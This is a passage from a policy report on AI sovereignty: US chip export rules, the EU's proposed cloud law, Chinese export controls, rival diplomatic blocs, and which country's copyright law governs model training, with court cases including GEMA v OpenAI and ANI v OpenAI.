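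The AI Alliance deserves credit for publishing disappointing results, including its failed attempt to change a model's values. Its second round of trials, planned for September to November 2026 with more sites and very different hardware, is a sensible next test.

All this is a long way from the frontier. The roadmap calls for a small base model, trained from scratch, by the end of 2026, and a frontier-scale effort no earlier than summer 2027, if the partners can find enough computing, data and money. Even if 15 countries each gave as much computing as Switzerland gave Apertus, and lost nothing by working apart, they would only just reach 10²⁶ operations, with no computing left for experiments.

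Federated training therefore still requires most of what Leicht's laboratory would buy. It lets partners use chips they already own and data they cannot legally move, but somebody has to pay for more chips and hire the researchers. Leicht would also make governments forfeit their stake if they left early, because a frontier effort takes years of steady spending. Tapestry, by contrast, lets partners leave with the model, which makes it easier to join but harder to count on anyone's support for four years.

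A middle power that accepts Leicht's two assumptions would need something like his laboratory, and Tapestry would not be enough. For a country with a few thousand GPUs and more modest aims, Tapestry is the better option. It would cost little to join, and the country would keep its trained staff and a copy of the weights even if the frontier-scale run never happened.

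## Is the world dividing into American, Chinese and other AI camps?

The United States and China are separating in chips and rented computing power, but many other countries still use technology from both. Models cross borders most easily, because anyone can download open weights. A proposed European law would move some public cloud contracts to European-owned companies. Governments have also formed two rival diplomatic groups around AI, and Kazakhstan has joined both.

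### Chips and rented computing

Companies headquartered in China already needed an American licence to buy advanced chips, wherever the chips were delivered, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May. But they could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train their models there over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap.

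The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future chips. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

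Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's performance in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would need more than eight months to repeat the training run of Apertus, a model well below the frontier. Below the threshold, a Chinese company can fine-tune a model or serve a modest number of users, but training a frontier model would take far too long. Renting from several linked data centres would not help much, because the rule counts them together.

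The restriction could slow releases from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

The United States and China still trade chips. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The seller must show that American customers have enough chips, and an American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times, so a Chinese company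 would be unwise to count on either the sales or the ban continuing.

A less prominent part of the November rule may matter more to other countries. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters don't need the licence if the exporter files reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips more easily than a Malaysian company can, which gives customers there another reason to rent from an American cloud. The rule could also slow national projects in countries with which the US has no dispute. The bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules.

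### Europe's plan for cloud services

Europe is trying hardest to separate itself from the United States in cloud services. EU-based providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022, according to European Commission figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The EU also spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT products and services.

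The Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June contains two proposed laws, a revision of the EU's Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). It also includes a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). CADA would have the more direct effect on who supplies AI, because it would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels.

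| Level | Main requirements | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes, if it guarantees that it need not report unexploited security flaws to American authorities |
| 2 | Staff and equipment in the EU, with protection against foreign data demands, sanctions and trade controls | Possibly |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting certain conditions |
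| 4 | EU ownership and control, including effective control of all the software | No |

Almost all public bodies would have to buy at level 1 or above. For sensitive work in fields such as health, transport, policing and defence, governments would assess the risks every two years and choose a higher level where necessary. A public body that had to change provider as a result would have 12 months to do so, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

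Level 3 recognition requires, among other things, that the provider's home country cannot compel cloud companies to disrupt their service. The United States would probably fail this test, given how quickly the Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A joint venture like the one between Thales and Google might pass level 3, since Thales owns most of it, but it would struggle to pass level 4 because Google develops the software.

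CADA reserves no fixed share of public buying for European-owned companies. How much work they gained would depend on how many services governments put at levels 3 and 4. Governments would also have to aim to award at least 25 per cent of their cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized companies. When public bodies buy innovative cloud or AI services, they would have to give bidders credit for using European technology, though the proposal suggests at most 15 points out of 120. An American bidder that earned 3 of those points would still beat a European rival that earned 12 if it led by ten points on everything else. Eubelius notes that even this small weighting could decide a close contest.

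Critics attack the proposal from opposite sides. American technology companies object to it, and Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*, complains that the text never defines its central term. CISPE, a trade association for cloud providers in Europe, worries about loopholes that would let the American giants continue as before, according to TechRadar's *'A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty'*. The exceptions create a large loophole. A public body could ignore its required level if no approved provider could do the work, or if the cost would be "disproportionate", for which CADA sets no threshold. Because European providers hold so little of the market, public bodies might use these exceptions often.

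Brookings also doubts that CADA would change purchasing much. CADA was still a proposal in September 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it can become law. Until then, the American companies' "sovereign" clouds are the easiest way for a European ministry to keep its data in the country.

Even level 4 would not free Europe from American hardware. Mistral, the main European developer of large models, now also rents out computing power, and Brookings describes the company's growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft's money and customers. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, similarly says of the chip proposals that the chip industry's supply chain is global (China Daily, 2026).

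### Models still cross borders

China has become the main alternative to the United States as a source of models. South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models in 2025. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, which makes them hard to confine to one camp. A ministry in Nairobi, for example, can download Qwen without signing a contract with Alibaba, joining an alliance or giving up its American cloud provider. Brookings observes that near-frontier Chinese models are so cheap to obtain that they weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

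National projects roughly show how far this mixing has gone. Most of those that build on a foreign model still use an American one, though Qwen has become more common since 2025. These choices show what governments and developers prefer, but the public may use different models, since someone in Bangkok can use ChatGPT whether or not the Thai government has adopted Qwen.

The separation is much sharper inside China. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the general public. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. Chinese users are therefore mostly limited to Chinese models, while Americans can download the leading Chinese models like anyone else.

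Beijing may also start to limit AI exports. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, app or API. They would exempt technology that developers have already published in papers or open-source releases, and new open-source exports would get a simpler licence. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

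The exemption for published technology removes most of the worry for a country that has already downloaded Qwen. Access to the next version is less certain, because a government can refuse even a simple licence. The draft would also leave online access unrestricted, although a supplier can cut it off within hours. If Chinese developers responded by publishing fewer weights and selling more online access, their foreign customers would become more dependent on them.

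Washington, by contrast, has loosened its written rules on exporting model weights. Its November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licences that the government never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that this also deleted the export category for the weights of certain advanced models. But the June order against Anthropic did not need a published category, so American models could still face a similar order.

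### Selling the whole American package

The US government also wants other countries to choose American technology for every layer of AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* describes these as packages of chips, servers, data systems, models, security and cloud services. The order's stated aims, quoted in CyberScoop, include the worldwide adoption of American standards and "governance models".

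Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program, because the Trump administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead these groups. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) explains that American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages. The chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for government finance, but no guaranteed customers.

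The world would be much more clearly divided into camps if many countries bought a full package, because a government that gets its cloud, models and security from one group of companies would find it expensive to replace any of them. But buyers have reasons to resist full packages, and the programme has already become more flexible. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal that includes only the layers the customer wants.

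Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. That would help the sellers without changing many countries' choices. The programme is too new for anyone to know whether this will happen, but large chip deals don't seem to depend on it. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce separately agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

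### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in late June, after France initially opposed it. Weeks earlier, the Commission had proposed a law to make Europe less dependent on American cloud services.

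China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, whose AlemLLM relied on a Chinese company's help, has both joined it and signed Pax Silica. The United States may not accept such dual participation for long. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that says countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

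An encyclopedia entry, *Pax Silica*, describes the founding declaration as non-binding, so the loyalty requested in the draft letter would go beyond what the signatories promised. The wording is also broad enough to cover a joint project unrelated to China, such as one between Japan and Germany. According to Brookings, this should worry middle powers more than the choice between Washington and Beijing.

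Ten countries went further in November by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. They are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

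Two members of the circle, Singapore and the Emirates, have publicly funded models built on Qwen, a Chinese model. Membership also doesn't guarantee trust, since the US government put Singapore on its list of risky destinations for chips within days of the declaration. Some governments also face opposition at home. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people have protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub covering about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

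AI rules are dividing into camps more slowly than chips are. Thirty-five countries have signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement", which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. Signatories can still pass strict laws. CADA would create a more practical division, because an American company would have to reorganise its staff, ownership or both to win the most sensitive European contracts.

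### Keeping a choice of suppliers

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers pool what is too expensive for one country, such as large training runs and computing, while each controls how it uses the results. They would keep buying American technology and would adapt open-weight models from any country when this was safe and cheap. The proposal includes shared reserves of advanced chips, and software that can move between clouds.

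These measures would protect against different losses. Portable software helps if a cloud company raises its prices or withdraws, and downloaded weights help if a developer does the same. A chip reserve would help for a few years at most because chips age quickly, and the United States would first have to permit the purchase. A government in one of the five countries on the November list might find even the purchase difficult.

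Brookings sees more promise in public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with the €10 billion in public money offered for Europe's planned AI "gigafactories". Most of the €2 trillion goes on things like roads and medicines, so the comparison overstates the potential for AI. Still, a hospital group that promises to buy a service for several years gives a new supplier income it can borrow against, without a new tax or subsidy. Europe, Japan and South Korea could also open these contracts to one another's companies. World trade rules limit how far governments could favour such suppliers, with exceptions for security.

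Earlier European projects suggest that a promise to cooperate isn't enough. Airbus had its own budget, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a European plan for a shared cloud, had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Brookings proposes starting with a few governments and companies, which would fund a project around Japan's Noetra. It estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which it acknowledges is far more than existing European and national funds can provide.

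For much less money, a single ministry can keep its documents and test questions in formats that any supplier can use, and try the same work on an American model and a Chinese or European one before signing a contract. It should repeat the comparison whenever it renews, because an alternative that nobody has tried for two years may no longer work.

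## Whose copyright law decides what a model may be trained on?

The copyright law of the country where the training happens usually applies, even if the text comes from a second country and the customers live in a third. A newspaper that objects may therefore find that the copying was legal where the developer did it. Its best remaining argument is often that the finished model, or an answer from it, contains the newspaper's own words.

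### One article in three countries

Copyright law is national. Under the Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty that nearly every country has joined, each member protects foreign authors as it protects its own. A Canadian newspaper therefore has a Canadian copyright in Canada and a Japanese one in Japan, subject to Japan's exceptions. Under this principle, which lawyers call territoriality, a court normally judges each act of copying by the law of the place where it happened.

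Suppose a developer downloads an article from a Canadian newspaper's website to a data centre in Japan, trains a model there, and sells access to it in Germany.

| Step | Where it happens | What the newspaper can probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the article and training on it | Japan | Very little, because Japanese law generally permits this |
| Copying the weights to a server in Frankfurt | Germany | Sue, if the court accepts that the weights contain the article |
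| Answering a German user's question | Germany | Sue, if the answer repeats enough of the article's wording |

If the developer serves its German customers from Japan, there is no middle step. The newspaper could also sue at home, arguing that the copying began in Canada, where its web server is. Courts in Delhi and Ontario have let cases over foreign training go ahead, without giving a final judgment on the training itself. Any personal information in the article also comes under privacy law, which works differently.

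### What the main rules permit

| Place | Operative words | Commercial training | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Use not meant to let anyone "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed" | Generally allowed | Usually not |
| Singapore, section 244 | "Computational data analysis", with "lawful access" | Allowed | No |
| EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive | "Lawfully accessible works" that the owner has not "expressly reserved" | Allowed | Yes, by opting out |
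| United States, section 107 | "Fair use" | Depends on the facts | Has no formal opt-out |
| United Kingdom, section 29A | "Research for a non-commercial purpose" | Needs permission | Yes |
| India, section 52(1)(a) | "Private or personal use, including research" | Allowed, in one provisional ruling | Unsettled |
| China | No exception specifically for data mining | Unclear | Unclear |

Japan adopted a copyright exception, Article 30-4, in 2018. It rests on the idea that copyright protects what people get from reading or watching a work, so it allows uses such as extracting patterns from a novel with a program, where no one is enjoying the story. The exception doesn't apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests. For example, a developer probably couldn't copy a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

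Singapore's exception is harder for copyright owners to avoid, because a contract cannot override it. A newspaper there can't ban AI training in its terms of use, but it can put its articles behind a paywall, and a developer that gets around the paywall does not have lawful access. The EU gives owners more control. A publisher can let people read an article for free and still reserve the right to train AI on it. The reservation is normally in a form that a crawler can read, and only research organisations and cultural institutions doing scientific research may ignore it.

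American judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. Their 2025 rulings depended heavily on the facts of each case. In San Francisco, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the same month as Alsup's ruling, largely because the authors suing Meta had too little evidence of harm to their market. In Delaware, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions.

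A company that trains in Britain needs permission from copyright owners. In December 2024, the British government proposed an opt-out like the EU's, but backed away after musicians and writers protested. China's 2023 rules for public chatbots require developers to respect intellectual property, but do not settle whether unlicensed training infringes it. In 2024, courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou ruled against AI platforms over images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The Hangzhou judges were more lenient about training than about the generated images.

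### Does the model itself contain a copy?

Stability AI, a British company, trained an image generator called Stable Diffusion on pictures from the web. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the company in London but dropped its main claim during the trial. Getty admitted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025).

Getty still had an argument about imports. British law treats an article made abroad as an "infringing copy" if making it in Britain would have broken copyright. Getty applied this rule to the model's weights, which Stability AI had brought into the country (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On 4 November 2025, the High Court judge agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule could in principle apply to software (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that a model is not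 an infringing copy if it has never stored a copy of the photographs.

Getty has permission to appeal the findings on secondary copyright infringement, an issue the judge said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a developer could train a model legally in Japan and still be unable to bring it into Britain. The ruling doesn't settle whether training in Britain is legal, because Getty withdrew that claim. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge had the order state that she had not decided it.

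A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over nine songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes GEMA's evidence that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The judges held that the memorised lyrics in the weights were themselves a reproduction, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not apply because it covers copying for analysis, not a lasting copy in the finished model.

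A model can reproduce a lyric even though nobody could read the lyric in its file of weights. If a lyric is 200 tokens long and a model samples each correct token with a probability of 99.9 per cent, it will reproduce the whole lyric exactly about 82 per cent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). At 90 per cent per token, it will do so less than once in a billion attempts. The first model holds the lyric in much the same practical sense as a compressed file does, while the second has learned some of the general patterns of such lyrics.

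Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, calls the two rulings divergent. The courts did disagree about what counts as a copy, but differences in the evidence explain part of the divergence. Getty's import claim did not depend on showing that Stable Diffusion had stored its photographs, while GEMA could get ChatGPT to output the song lyrics. Under the Munich court's approach, a developer that prevents memorisation faces much less legal risk. The Apertus team's method of leaving some tokens out of the training objective would probably help.

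The Munich order also applies only in Germany. It forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure there, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI could move its servers elsewhere, but German users would still receive answers containing the lyrics, which the court also found infringing. OpenAI appealed in December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

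### Suing at home over training abroad

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in Delhi for training on its articles and reproducing them in answers. OpenAI replied that the training took place on servers outside India. Mondaq reports that OpenAI cited Getty's withdrawn claim as a precedent and added that its terms of use require disputes to be heard in San Francisco.

Justice Amit Bansal rejected these objections on 24 July 2026. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that he treated storage on American servers as the last step in a process that began when OpenAI accessed ANI's articles in India. If a court could consider only the last step, infringers could avoid Indian law by moving that step abroad. ANI's Delhi office and OpenAI's users across India also supported jurisdiction. This reasoning goes further than most courts have gone, because it would let almost any country hear a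 claim about training on a local website. Bansal said only that he could not conclude at this stage that the court lacked jurisdiction.

ANI then lost its request for an order to stop OpenAI while the case continues. Bansal held that storing an article electronically is reproduction, even if the developer deletes it after training. But he found that the law on fair dealing protected OpenAI. He interpreted "research" to include work by machines, and "private" use to include use inside a company, since no outsider could read the stored articles. This is a generous reading of "private", because OpenAI was using the articles to build a product for millions of people.

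Bansal separately considered whether OpenAI's use was fair. ANI had not shown that it lost subscribers or sales, and ChatGPT's news summaries referred readers to ANI's site. ANI had also offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in 2024, which suggested that money would adequately compensate it if it won. ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawler but had not. He added that an order against OpenAI, an American company, would harm the language models being developed in India, and he counted this in OpenAI's favour.

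ANI's weak evidence limits the ruling. Its examples of copied articles dated from after the models were trained, so they probably came from live web searches. The prompts were also designed to extract the original text, yet the answers still differed substantially from the articles. Bansal contrasted this with the Munich case, where simple requests had been enough to extract the text. He left for trial the question of whether the models had memorised anything, and he did not rule on training with pirated or paywalled articles.

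Canadian publishers including the Toronto Star, The Globe and Mail and the CBC sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. OpenAI said the case belonged in the United States because it had collected the articles and trained its models outside Canada. A year later, an Ontario Superior Court judge decided that the case could go ahead in Ontario, because OpenAI did business with customers there and the publishers also accused it of breaching their websites' terms of use. The ruling did not decide whether Canadian copyright law covers copying on an American server.

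### A Hungarian singer's dolphins

The EU's highest court has had one case on generative AI so far, and may decide it without ruling on training. In July 2023, a Hungarian website owned by Like Company reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot for a summary. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the chatbot described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, but neither measurement was in the article.

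The publisher Like Company sued Google for using its articles in training and in answers. It relied on a separate EU right that protects publishers against online use of their press publications, rather than on copyright. *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (Preiss, 2026) reports that, at the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked whether training outside the EU escapes EU copyright rules. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes Google's argument that Hungarian law could not apply to such training.

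On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to leave the training questions unanswered. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of them. But he wrote that EU law generally allows training under the exception for text and data mining, according to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

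Szpunar's view of opt-outs would help publishers. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and even a sentence in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. He also thinks developers may not train on pirate libraries or get around technical barriers.

His test for answers is stricter. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but its developer can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall to fetch the article, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original. The dolphin summary probably does not infringe, since much of it was invented. The judges often follow such advice but don't have to, and they have not yet ruled.

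### Can the AI Act reach training abroad?

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Recital 106, in the Act's introduction, extends the copyright policy requirement to developers that train outside the EU. The aim, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, is "a level playing field", so that developers can't gain an advantage in Europe by training where the rules are looser. A company that trained in Japan would therefore have to honour a French newspaper's opt-out to sell the model in France, even though Japanese law gives such an opt-out little weight.

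Lawyers have found two weaknesses in this. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that the recital mentions training abroad but Article 53 does not. Recitals help judges interpret a law, but they don't have the same legal force as its articles. The second weakness is territoriality. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) notes that training is governed mainly by the copyright law of the place where it happens. A developer that trains in Japan has not obviously broken EU copyright law, so it is hard to say what a policy of complying with EU law would require of it. Quintais thinks the recital adds more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models* reports that France's advisory council on copyright has also commissioned a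 study of which law applies.

Even if the duty is valid, it would be difficult to enforce. The Act does not give a newspaper its own claim for payment. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it would first have to find out that the developer had ignored opt-outs. The public summary of training content is of limited help, because developers need to name only the websites they took the most from, and these are unlikely to include a small local newspaper.

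The duty could still change what developers do, since preparing one set of training data is simpler than preparing a separate one for Europe. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. If they do, a publisher's refusal would have some effect even on training in Japan or Singapore, but only at companies that choose to honour it.

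### India's plan for a single licence

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed a scheme under the slogan "One Nation, One License, One Payment". Developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and copyright owners could not refuse. Once a developer started selling its system, it would pay a share of its revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A central body would collect the money and distribute it to owners.

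This would partly avoid the problem of territoriality, because developers would have to pay when they sell a system rather than when they make copies in a particular place. They would gain much less by moving their training abroad. The arrangement would also spare small Indian companies from negotiating with thousands of publishers.

Dividing the money would be harder than collecting it. At a rate of 1 per cent, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $100 million, which is one dollar per work if shared equally among 100 million works. Any other division would require judging how much each work contributed to the model, which nobody can reliably measure. The plan would not help owners who would rather keep their work out of a model altogether. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented from the committee's plan and preferred an exception with an opt-out.

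The government invited comments, but the plan was not yet law when Bansal ruled on ANI's request in July, so he decided the case under the existing Copyright Act. He observed that developing a language model would be uneconomic if it required licences from many sources, which is the problem a single licence is supposed to solve. But if training is already fair dealing, developers have no reason to accept a licence fee, and parliament would have to change the Act to make them pay.

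### Japan and imitations of its animation

Japan's copyright law is among the world's most permissive on AI training, but its government and publishers have objected strongly to what some models produce. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, at the end of September 2025, and users quickly made clips that resembled Pokémon, One Piece and other Japanese series. In October, Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for intellectual property strategy, called anime and manga irreplaceable treasures and said the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright.

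CODA, an association whose members include Studio Ghibli and Toei Animation, wrote to OpenAI later that month to demand that it stop training on members' works without permission. OpenAI had at first expected copyright owners to opt out if they didn't want their characters in Sora. CODA replied that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a developer cannot escape liability by letting owners object afterwards.

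This seems to contradict Article 30-4, but CODA could argue that the article's exception doesn't apply. According to guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the exception does not cover training if the developer also intends the model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, because people will then enjoy that expression. A video model tuned to draw Pikachu might therefore fall outside the exception, while one that has only learned the general look of anime probably wouldn't, since copyright doesn't protect a style. Article 30-4 also matters only if Japanese law applies, which is another difficulty for CODA because OpenAI is an American company that may well have trained Sora outside Japan.

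OpenAI promised owners more control over their characters soon after the release. In March 2026 it announced that it was closing Sora, apparently to concentrate on other products rather than because of the complaints. By then the dispute had moved to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In February, clips of Ultraman and Detective Conan made with its Seedance 2.0 model led the Japanese government to open an inquiry, and ByteDance said it would strengthen its safeguards. In both cases the government pressed the companies over their outputs but did not change Article 30-4, which let it defend Japanese animators without making training in Japan harder.

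### Do permissive rules attract training?

In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that countries with restrictive copyright rules lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. He accepts the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise but thinks it leads to somewhat less economic growth than an unrestricted exception would. He says creators would still have protection without the opt-out because copyright also applies to what a model produces. Meta, which would gain a great deal from looser rules, paid for the research.

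There is only modest evidence so far that permissive copyright law attracts AI development. Japan has had its copyright exception, Article 30-4, since 2019 and Singapore has had one since 2021, but neither has become a major centre for training frontier models. Most of that training happens in the United States, where developers spent billions of dollars before any court had ruled on whether training was fair use. Chips, electricity, money and skilled people seem to matter much more. However, there is no way to check whether Japan would have even less AI development without its exception.

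The price of data looks small next to the price of computing. Data accounted for only about 13 per cent of the budget of South Korea's model contest. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about two weeks of its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That settlement compensated authors for pirated books, so it's a poor guide to the cost of licensing all training data. The number of copyright owners may be a bigger obstacle than the price, particularly for a start-up without a legal department.

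Biga's case is stronger for national models. A strict national rule restricts developers that train at home, but foreign developers can train abroad on the same newspapers and sell their models in the strict country. Apertus, whose developers respected opt-outs, had less text to train on than any competitor that ignored them. The strict country then ends up with weaker models of its own, and its publishers are not much better protected.

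Szpunar's point about outputs is less convincing. A chatbot can give a newspaper's readers the facts without copying the newspaper's wording, and his test would allow this. The publisher could lose most of its income that way and have no claim under copyright. Some control over training, or payment for it, would protect the publisher earlier.

A country could instead attach the duty to selling a model. Recital 106 and India's licence plan try to do this in different ways, and Getty's import argument would do it if it succeeded. The EU and India have enough customers to make this credible, because few developers would give up either market over a licence fee. Iceland has too few, so a developer that disliked its terms could leave. A small country that wants a national model may do better to buy the rights to local books and news and share them with domestic developers, as South Korea did for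 its contest. Publishers then get paid at least once, though foreign developers can still train on whatever is freely available online.

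## Can governments and communities keep training data from leaving?

Governments and communities can keep training data from leaving if nobody has published it and they control who has access. They have much less power over a model already trained on the data, because few laws are clear about whether trained weights count as the data itself.

### What is left to withhold

Crawlers copied most of the open web long ago, and developers in many countries now have those copies, so the owners of the original material can do little except bring copyright claims. But a lot of useful data has never been public. Hospitals have medical records, state archives have papers that nobody has scanned, factories have logs from their machines, and radio stations have decades of speech in languages with little text online. Chatbot companies have their users' conversations, which are harder for a government to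 keep in the country because the company itself may be taking them abroad.

Data can also leave a country without anyone sending the data files abroad. An engineer in another country can log in and read records on a local server. A developer can train a model inside the country and export the weights, as the sites in a federated project do. A data localisation law that covers only where companies store their files would not prevent either.

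| Rules | Is sending data abroad for training a transfer? | Do they cover the trained weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Only if certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, get access | Yes, if the model can reveal its training data |
| China | Yes, and so is remote access from abroad | Unsettled |
| EU (GDPR) | Yes, if one organisation makes the data available to another abroad | Yes, if someone could realistically extract personal data |
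| Trade agreements | Yes, and they generally protect it | No specific rule |

### Selling Americans' data

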